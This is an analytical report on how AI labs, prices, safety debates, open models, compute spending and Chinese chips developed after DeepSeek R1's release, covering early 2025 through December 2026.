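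On 5 February OpenAI let people use ChatGPT's web search without an account. It had announced plans to bring search to free and logged-out users in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), published in October, nearly three months before R1. In December it extended search to everyone with an account. TweakTown's *ChatGPT makes previously paid feature available to everyone* linked the February change to DeepSeek, writing that OpenAI had been "rushing to fortify its market share". DeepSeek might have affected the date of a change OpenAI had already decided to make.

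Google's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, has an even weaker connection to R1. Google launched it for subscribers in December 2024, and a February notice to business customers still listed it as part of the paid Gemini Advanced plan (Google, 2025). On 13 March, Google made it free to use a few times a month. Citron (2025), in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*, attributed the wider access to "incredible enthusiasm" from users.

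Google more likely had in mind its rival OpenAI, which had released its own agent, also called deep research, in early February. TechRadar's *Gemini Deep Research just got even smarter and it’s now free* noted that only paying ChatGPT users could get OpenAI's agent, starting at $20 a month, and called the free version a huge win for Google.

It is less clear whether Altman's promise about GPT-5 was a reaction to DeepSeek. On 12 February he said that free users would have unlimited access to it and that subscribers would be able to run it at higher levels of intelligence (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 was to combine OpenAI's reasoning models with its ordinary ones, as some of the staff had wanted, but that does not explain the unlimited free access. Competition from a free and capable chatbot is a plausible reason, although he did not give it.

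OpenAI began offering GPT-5 to free users on 7 August 2025, but moved them to a smaller model once they reached a usage limit. Earlier that year, when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February, only subscribers to the top-priced Pro plan could use it in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

### What a job cost with each model

The table shows the cost of having a model read one million tokens and write one million, at each company's list prices in early 2025.

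| Model | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $75.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | $18.00 |
| OpenAI o1-mini, original price | $3.00 | $12.00 | $15.00 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $5.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $2.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1, off-peak from 26 February | $0.14 | $0.55 | $0.69 |

Before o3-mini, a developer who wanted o1's level of performance from OpenAI paid about 27 times R1's price. OpenAI said that o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, and it cost only twice as much as R1. But it could not read images, and it knew far fewer facts than o1. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, it scored 13.8% on a test of basic factual questions, compared with 47% for o1.

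Developers could also get access to o3-mini more easily than they had to o1. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, wrote that they needed to have spent at least $100 with OpenAI, whereas o1 had been limited to the company's highest tier of customers.

In early 2025, o3-mini cost 63% less than o1-mini had. OpenAI later lowered o1-mini's price to match. OpenAI's reference page for developers, *o1-mini*, therefore lists both models at the same prices, $1.10 and $4.40, and does not show the earlier difference.

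The totals are also based on every model producing the same number of output tokens, which rarely happens. Reasoning is billed as output, so a model that reasons for twice as long costs about twice as much for the same answer. If R1 needed two output tokens for every one that o3-mini produced, their output would cost almost the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also answer without reasoning, at $15 per million tokens of answers. R1 would cost slightly more, about $15.33, if it produced six tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer.

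Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini* claimed that o3-mini matched or beat DeepSeek's pricing once caching and hosting were taken into account, but caching, a discount on text the model has read before, widened the gap. OpenAI charged $0.55 per million cached tokens for o3-mini and DeepSeek charged $0.14 for R1, which made o3-mini about four times as expensive on cached text, compared with twice as expensive on uncached text. O3-mini could match or beat the cost of R1 for a company that ran R1 on its own machines to avoid sending data to DeepSeek, but that company would not be paying DeepSeek's price.

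### Why Anthropic could hold its price

Anthropic still charged $3 and $15 when it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks after R1's release. The job above would have cost more than six times as much with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with R1, and more than three times as much as with o3-mini. In a later comparison, the anonymous price tracker geminipricing.pages.dev also lists Anthropic's main model at $3 and $15, which is more than it lists for OpenAI's and Google's.

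This was partly because R1 had undercut o1's price far more than Claude's. Anthropic had no expensive reasoning model whose price was hard to justify next to R1's.

Anthropic's customers were also paying for coding ability that R1 did not clearly match. Even the older Sonnet had scored slightly higher than R1 at repairing real software, and programmers were among its most loyal users. A few dollars per million tokens is small compared with engineers' salaries, so modestly better code can be worth the extra cost to their employer. Some businesses would not have sent their code to a Chinese company, however low its prices.

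Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for its predecessor, which was in effect a price cut because the new model was better and could reason before answering. It billed reasoning at the same rate as other output, so developers who turned it on got better answers but paid more. Free users could try the model but not its reasoning mode, which Anthropic kept for subscribers even after OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made theirs free.

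Anthropic did not publicly give these reasons for its pricing, so they are inferred from its position in the market. Its decision shows that R1 did not force every Western developer to lower its list prices.

### Did R1 start a price war?

By late February some news reports described a general fall in prices. *DeepSeek introduces discounted off-peak pricing for AI model developers* (Aaj News, 2025) reported that OpenAI had cut prices and Google's Gemini had introduced discounted tiers since the release of DeepSeek's assistant. The article had the order of events right but described Google's changes too favorably.

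Google's *Gemini 2.0* announced that "we continue to reduce costs". According to TalkAndroid's *Google Expands Gemini 2.0 Models With Flash, Pro, and Flash-Lite*, Gemini 1.5 Flash had cost $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and twice as much for longer ones. The new Flash-Lite charged the lower rates for prompts of any length. Developers who sent short prompts therefore paid the same as before for a somewhat better model, and only those who sent long prompts paid less.

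The Decoder noted that the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash was more expensive than 1.5 Flash for most uses. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, a third more than 1.5 Flash for short prompts and a third less for long ones. Developers saved money by switching only if more than a third of their tokens came from requests with long prompts. Google's models, at least those that did not reason, were already far cheaper than R1, so Google did not need to cut prices in response to DeepSeek.

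DeepSeek itself had more customers than it could serve in February 2025, and it was not behaving like a company in a price war. It had done so in the past, and its August 2024 price cut caused a stir in the industry, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%*. Early in February 2025, it stopped developers from adding money to their accounts, blaming a shortage of server capacity, and did not let them resume for more than two weeks. During the pause, on 10 February, it ended V3's promotional price, according to Awesome Capital (2025).

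DeepSeek introduced off-peak discounts on 26 February, cutting R1's price by 75% and V3's by half between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reported that DeepSeek aimed to reduce spikes in demand. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* (2025) reported that the move could still put pressure on competitors. A developer in California could use R1 at a quarter of the usual price from 8:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. local time.

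In August 2026, DeepSeek again varied its prices by time of day, this time as part of a sharp increase. The Standard reported that peak hours cost twice as much as other hours.

The price of o3-mini is therefore the only large cut by a Western company in these weeks that R1 might have caused. OpenAI had settled on the model before R1, but it could have chosen the price as late as launch day. It presented the price as part of a longer decline, saying it had cut its price per token by 95% since GPT-4. That is roughly a fivefold fall each year over the 22 months or so since GPT-4's release.

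At that rate, o1-mini's price of $12 per million output tokens would have fallen to about $6.50 in the four and a half months before o3-mini came out. At the tenfold annual fall that Altman described in February, it would have fallen to about $4.90. OpenAI charged $4.40 for o3-mini, which was a better model. The cut was steeper than usual, as one would expect if DeepSeek had put pressure on OpenAI. But prices fall in uneven steps, and the gap between $4.90 and $4.40 is too small to prove that it did. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI made an even larger cut in June 2025, lowering the price of o3 by 80% less than two months after releasing it.

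## What lab leaders and former staff said about safety and racing

In early 2025, DeepSeek's rivals said much more about prices, chips and who had which ideas first than about whether a closer race would make AI more dangerous. In the first days, most people who raised the subject worked outside the big companies, and one of them had recently left OpenAI. Dario Amodei discussed it at length in early February, and Demis Hassabis did so at a summit in Paris the following week.

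### How people read Altman's promise

In his posts of 27 January, Altman promised earlier releases and better models but did not mention safety. He came closest when he referred to OpenAI's mission, which the company defines as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he did so only to explain why OpenAI needed more compute.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks advanced systems could kill everyone, took Altman's promise to "pull up some releases" as a decision to race. He paraphrased Altman as saying he would "go faster and take less precautions". Mowshowitz otherwise thought Altman had responded to R1 gracefully.

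Altman had promised only earlier releases. A company can launch sooner without cutting any tests, for instance by adding staff and chips or leaving out a feature. In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed its gpt-oss release, citing safety tests. Still, testing takes time, and Altman did not say what OpenAI would give up to release earlier.

Mowshowitz worried more about Washington than about OpenAI. He feared a panic like the one over the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the US. He thought the US might then rush to build superhuman AI before China with no plan for controlling it, and that officials might even press companies to drop their safety work. He thought that giving up export controls and publishing the best American models would be just as deadly a mistake.

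### Adler's "really bad equilibrium"

Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, announced his departure on the same Monday that Altman posted and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, quotes posts in which Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need his retirement savings.

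Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". No lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue human goals and values, and he thought racing faster made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. Even if one lab wanted to be careful, others could "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which pushed every lab to speed up. He called this "a really bad equilibrium" and hoped labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop it.

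R1 cannot have caused Adler to leave. He quit in mid-November, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, about two months before DeepSeek released the model. The posts Nolan quoted don't mention DeepSeek. Adler may have picked that Monday to post because people were suddenly paying attention to the race, or the date may have been a coincidence.

His statement is therefore better evidence of what worried a safety researcher inside OpenAI in 2024 than of how anyone reacted to R1. But R1 illustrated his argument well, since a company few Americans had heard of had just caught up with o1. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the contest more starkly to the Financial Times as "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

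People still at the labs made similar appeals later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

### Clark on a "one-way ratchet"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the few people at a leading lab who wrote about R1's risks that Monday. In *Import AI 397*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) focused less on how good R1 was than on how easily others could copy its abilities. The distilled Llama and Qwen models had become good reasoners from 800,000 examples alone.

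Clark concluded that anyone who wanted to control the spread of such systems had to guard chips, electricity and also the websites where people used reasoning models, because chains of thought taken from those sites could become training data. OpenAI had guarded against this by hiding o1's reasoning. But anyone could now download R1 and generate as many chains of thought as they liked, so "all these forms of control have become moot". He wrote that AI capabilities worldwide "just took a one-way ratchet forward", but he also gave "kudos to DeepSeek for being so bold".

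Clark (2025) returned to the subject in *Import AI 399* on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. He thought that the startup Prime Intellect had proved the point by releasing 1.4 million samples for training reasoning models.

Clark was right that a company could no longer keep the technique from others by hiding its model's reasoning. The word "moot" is too strong if he also meant chip controls, because a developer still needs a capable base model and the hardware to run it. He continued to support chip controls, and in September 2025 he urged Congress to strengthen them.

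### Anthropic's bioweapons tests

Amodei said almost nothing about safety in his first long response to R1, an essay on export controls. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* quoted a complaint about this from AI podcast host Nathan Labenz. Labenz counted 24 uses of "control", all about exports, and none of "safe", "safety" or "alignment". He found this strange for the head of a company that describes itself as doing AI safety and research. Amodei had often written about the dangers of AI elsewhere, so the count is a poor guide to his views, but it does show how seldom safety came up in the argument about DeepSeek, even from him.

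A week later, he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

Amodei did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though he said they might be later that year or the next. He called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and urged them to take AI safety seriously, especially the risk of AI systems acting autonomously. His evidence was about people misusing a model, which is a different risk. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI more reliable.

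Amodei did not say in the interview which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, or how. Anthropic (2025) gave some details on 6 March, when it told the White House that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's "no blocks whatsoever". Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek's model had shown no direct capabilities relevant to national security, which agrees with what Amodei had said about the danger.

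The only published refusal counts are for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update to R1. Clark (2025) reported them that September in *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to members of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Anthropic had given the model 24 expert-level questions, all rated "concerning" by specialists. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark wrote only that the original R1 "rarely refused" such questions.

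DeepSeek's updated model therefore answered 20 of the 24 questions, while Anthropic's own models answered about half. That is a large difference for such a small test. Haley Stevens, the representative who had asked about the tests, wrote that Claude would "consistently refuse" such requests, but Clark's figures do not support that.

None of these three accounts includes the questions, which Anthropic had an obvious safety reason to keep private. The accounts also leave out the original R1's score, how Anthropic ran the model, how many times it asked each question and how accurate the answers were. Accuracy is important because a refusal rate only measures whether a model answers, and answers that get the biology wrong are of little use to an attacker. Clark wrote that DeepSeek's R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

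Better refusals in R1 would have deterred casual users more than determined ones, who could have removed the refusals with further training, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss in its own tests. The researcher who had led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI asked in Lawfare what would happen once a "DeepSeek for bioweapons", a model with real ability and no safeguards, was widely available. By Anthropic's account, R1 lacked safeguards but did not have that ability.

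Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and had an interest in these results. It cited the tests when asking for more government testing of AI models, and Clark used his answers to argue for tighter limits on DeepSeek's access to chips. Anthropic's concession that R1 was not yet dangerous is therefore more believable than its criticism, though nothing in Clark's figures suggests that the criticism was wrong.

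Clark also wrote that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to the basics of responsible development. But Mowshowitz had noted in January that the company had signed a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He considered the document symbolic, though a good sign. Clark may have meant that DeepSeek had no detailed testing policy of its own, a complaint he made in the same answers.

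Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, suggested that science fiction might help people in China think about such questions, and wrote that if *The Three-Body Problem* was any indication, "things will be OK". Mowshowitz thought the novels recommended paranoia and a merciless use of power, so he was not reassured.

### The Paris summit

Most of the attention at the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February went to investment and international competition rather than safety. According to Newcomer's *Safety Third Is the New Motto at Paris AI Action Summit*, the summit's annual report was announced in a back room while Altman, Pichai and Amodei mingled with world leaders and "stressed the importance of moving fast".

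Hassabis spoke most directly about racing, telling Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He wanted rules but said "it has to be international", because otherwise nations would compete with one another. He was not hopeful, saying that countries seemed to be cooperating less on climate change, for example, and he had no specific plan for bringing governments together. The US and the UK refused to sign the summit's communiqué.

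He had doubts about open models too. He called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, but asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose technology for harm. He expected developers to build powerful agents because such agents would be useful, and said they would be "even more powerful in the wrong hands". He did not single out DeepSeek in these remarks.

That same week, Hassabis told reporters that DeepSeek had made no scientific advance and that people exaggerated how cheap it was. This is consistent with his worry about a race, because companies and governments speed up when they believe a rival is close, whether or not they are right.

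In a statement, Amodei's company, Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". It said that keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks and its effects on work deserved more attention. It wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the dangers. Newcomer's description of Amodei as a champion of speed is therefore incomplete. Anthropic did write that "we must move faster", but it was asking for a quicker response to AI, not quicker releases.

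Many civil society groups were also disappointed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague.

### Agreeing with a rival or staying ahead of it

Adler and Hassabis thought competition made restraint riskier, because a lab that waits may be overtaken by one that doesn't. Amodei agreed. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI regulation in the US often argued that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". He and Hassabis differed mainly on what to do about it.

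Hassabis wanted common rules. The strongest objection to relying on them came from Amodei, who argued that nobody can enforce them on both the US and China. A single law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, so each knows that the others must take the same precautions. He described relations between the two countries as "Hobbesian international anarchy" and said that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation tried to discuss AI safety.

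He still thought the US should try to reach an agreement. It might make things 10% safer, he said, and "we should absolutely seize that 10%". But he believed the two countries would pause only if they saw truly compelling evidence of danger to both, and that the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task".

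Mowshowitz questioned whether restraint always puts a developer at a disadvantage. He argued that alignment work helps a developer win, because without it nobody can sensibly trust an AI with the most valuable tasks. This is a good reason to make products reliable, but a weaker reason to hold back a finished model for months of further tests.

Amodei preferred to rely on his proposed two-year lead over China, with six months of it set aside for safety. He thought American labs could get this lead by going faster, but they would then have less time to be careful. Export controls would instead widen the gap by slowing China, without reducing that time. He acknowledged that the plan "may be futile".

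The most serious objection is that the lead might not last long enough to use. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, argued in The Spectator that R1 relied on engineering methods that other teams could easily copy, not on a secret breakthrough. He wrote that any American innovation would reach other countries within months, so a lead would be "a fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems.

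Clark gave the House committee Anthropic's estimate that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. A six-month pause for safety at that point would have used up the entire lead.

Amodei could reply that this is why he wanted to control chips, which are much harder to copy than ideas. That answers part of Leahy's objection, but a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei's plan needed them all to slow down together. He was counting on a law to make them do it, and Congress had not passed one.

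## How the claims of January 2025 compare with events up to December 2026

Enough time has passed to check most of the forecasts that Western lab leaders made after R1. Several were right about the direction of change but included no figures, so a wide range of outcomes would have fitted them.

### OpenAI's lead

Sam Altman promised "much better models" on 27 January 2025 and said four days later that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

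He was right about the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. At their highest settings, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so OpenAI's gain roughly matched that pace over the eight months between the two releases. Elon Musk's forecast that xAI would soon have something better than R1 also came true. R1 was about as good as o1, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 2.51.

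OpenAI kept its lead for a while and then lost it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, which let it dominate the frontier for a time. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount in late 2025, and they overtook OpenAI's. In Raschka's comparison of publicly available models on 3 December 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score.

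Altman's forecast was therefore correct but too mild. He also did not say how large the lead would be or over whom. In January 2025 most people would have assumed he meant a lead over DeepSeek, but the company that overtook OpenAI was American.

### Did open models surpass proprietary ones?

Yann LeCun had written that R1 showed open source models "surpassing proprietary ones". Raschka's comparison is one way to test this. For each major open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind by this measure. OpenAI had launched its preview of o1 130 days before R1's release, on 12 September 2024.

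The best open model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no open model had improved on it.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI reports an average delay since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

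| Measure (2026) | How far the best open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka's comparison of general ability, 3 December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index of general ability | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The most likely reason for the difference between public and private benchmark results is that developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not. The test questions can also appear in a model's training data. If so, the three-month figure makes open models look better than they are.

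The measures also differ on whether open models have been catching up. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026, closer than R1 had been, though Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has risen from three months to four.

However, all of them show open models behind closed ones, so LeCun was wrong about the models' ability in January 2025 and would still have been wrong in December 2026. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

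"Surpassing" could also have meant improving faster. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, found that the length of tasks open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But this assumes that a small difference between two noisy trends will persist, and Epoch AI's averages suggest the opposite.

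LeCun's claim looks better judged by what businesses chose to use. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. In November 2026 The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs regarded this as a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, so they had a reason to emphasise how far the models had spread.

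Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that businesses would increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, while closed labs could pull ahead by training on feedback from their own users. This division of the market is plausible, because a company that sorts a million invoices a month may not need the best model, and price matters at that volume.

### Who kept up on reasoning

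In early 2025, several companies could make a good reasoning model cheaply. Dario Amodei called this a "crossover point" and thought it would end quickly as the leading labs raised their spending.

Many companies' models were still close in capability at the end of that year. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 of each other on the study's scale, or around four months of progress. The ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

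The Chinese companies near the front changed, but their number did not shrink. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gave a timeline of key open-weight models. The entries after R1 are:

- **2025:** Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, MiniMax-M1 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August.
- **2026:** Zhipu's GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

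OpenAI is the only Western company among them. Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, because Lambert left out Llama 4. Mistral's last entry is from December 2023. Amazon released an open model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, too late to be included in the lecture. It was the best American open model, but it was 175 days behind the best closed models.

Amodei was therefore wrong if he meant that only a few rich labs would soon be able to make competitive reasoning models, since Moonshot and Zhipu made them with far fewer chips than the leading American labs had. But he may have meant only that matching the best models would soon cost much more than the $294,000 DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement learning. That is probably true, but outsiders can't check because the leading labs don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning.

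The method also seems to have taken longer to exploit than one would have expected from R1. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was simply the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving about a year later than it did at OpenAI. If so, one of the best-funded labs needed most of 2025 to get the full benefit of a technique that DeepSeek had described publicly in January.

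### DeepSeek's V4

DeepSeek's next big release, V4-Pro, launched on 24 April 2026 and had much less impact than R1. On one benchmark, it reached a level that closed models had first reached five to nine months earlier, a longer lag than R1's. Lambert's timeline omits V4, although it lists three other Chinese models from the same spring and summer. The selection is one person's judgement, but someone choosing key models in early 2025 could hardly have omitted R1.

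OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they talked about DeepSeek. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Mark Chen congratulated it. By the time DeepSeek released V4, both companies had accused it of distilling their models and were presenting it to Washington as an enforcement problem.

V4 was also less surprising than R1, which had been the first open reasoning model at o1's level and was free when its rivals were not. By April 2026, free reasoning models were common, and several Chinese companies published strong ones. Low prices did not set DeepSeek apart for long either, since it raised them sharply in August.

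### How fast costs fell

Amodei had guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling by about 4x a year. Ho and colleagues made a careful attempt to measure part of this. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. They then found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among the best models. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

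The 6x estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a fall of 4x a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Amodei's 4x fits within that range, but so would almost any other guess. His figure also included cheaper hardware, which the 6x estimate does not, so if 6x is right, he underestimated the fall.

A faster trend makes DeepSeek's V3 look less exceptional. At Amodei's 4x a year, V3 was ahead of the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost more than $45 million to train. At 6x a year the threshold rises to about $67 million, though it is only about $32 million if the two models were just seven months apart. The later estimate therefore favours Amodei, who had called V3 "on-trend at best", and Demis Hassabis, who had said DeepSeek was not an outlier on efficiency. It doesn't prove either right, because Anthropic has still not published what Sonnet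 cost.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also released data on how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were nearly identical by this measure, although they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Sonnet 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 version, which was very good at coding.

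This supports Amodei's practice of dating Sonnet by its original pretraining, but it also supports his critic m-ric, who had suspected that the newer Sonnet owed its coding ability to later training. V3 was competing with a model that had finished its final stage of training recently, although its expensive pretraining was old.

Kaplan's article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also bears on a bigger question from January 2025, whether better methods or more chips would matter most. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That figure is about 30 times what V3 needed. At the rate in DeepSeek's own cost estimate, pretraining on that scale would cost around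 $160 million, a small sum next to the industry's spending on data centres.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because labs use chips to run experiments and serve customers, as well as to train the final model.

### Spending on compute

The clearest outcome is that companies did not cut their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The totals include warehouses and other non-AI spending, but AI data centres account for most of the growth.

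| Period | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | About $250 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About $114 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion |
| All of 2026 (companies' forecasts) | $720–740 billion |

The first two figures follow from his percentages. The four companies spent nearly half as much in one quarter of 2025 as in all of 2024, and they expected to spend almost three times the 2024 total in 2026. Meta had planned to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, a plan Mark Zuckerberg defended after R1, and its forecast for 2026 was $135–145 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October 2026, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

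Sales of AI chips also rose. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, but this happened before R1's release.

Satya Nadella and others had predicted this, citing the Jevons paradox. As a rough calculation, suppose that each year the compute needed for a given result falls to a sixth, as Ho and colleagues estimate for training, and developers buy 2.5 times as much compute. They would then get about 15 times as much out of it. If lower costs were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.5, above the 1 that the paradox requires.

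Nadella was right that total use of compute would rise, but nobody has shown that it rose because AI became cheaper. Models also became much more capable over those two years, and companies bought chips partly because they feared falling behind. His prediction that AI use would "skyrocket" is too vague to test.

The growth also has not shown that the money was well spent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* on 31 October 2026 that five technology giants might spend as much as $828 billion that year, and that worries about this spending had helped erase $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100. Investors had wiped out a similar amount on 27 January 2025 because of a similar worry, that AI might need fewer chips than companies were buying.

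### Chips in China

Amodei argued that well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and that Huawei would not be able to replace Nvidia's chips any time soon. Events have strongly supported his claim about Huawei.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, although the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000.

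SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has the computing power of more than a million H100s, about 14 times as much as China's showpiece data centre. The Chinese site therefore doesn't have vastly more computing power than the 50,000 older Nvidia chips that people suspected DeepSeek of having in January 2025.

The gap in total production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, will ease by 2028. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of that memory by then, up from nearly three times.

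Chinese companies have nonetheless found uses for Huawei's chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. However, running a finished model is easier than training one. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, partly because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. A US official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells would fit that preference. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

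It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Huawei would have been behind Nvidia without them, though probably by less, because the controls also restrict the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. The policy also kept changing. After the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, the Council on Foreign Relations, which argued for keeping the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

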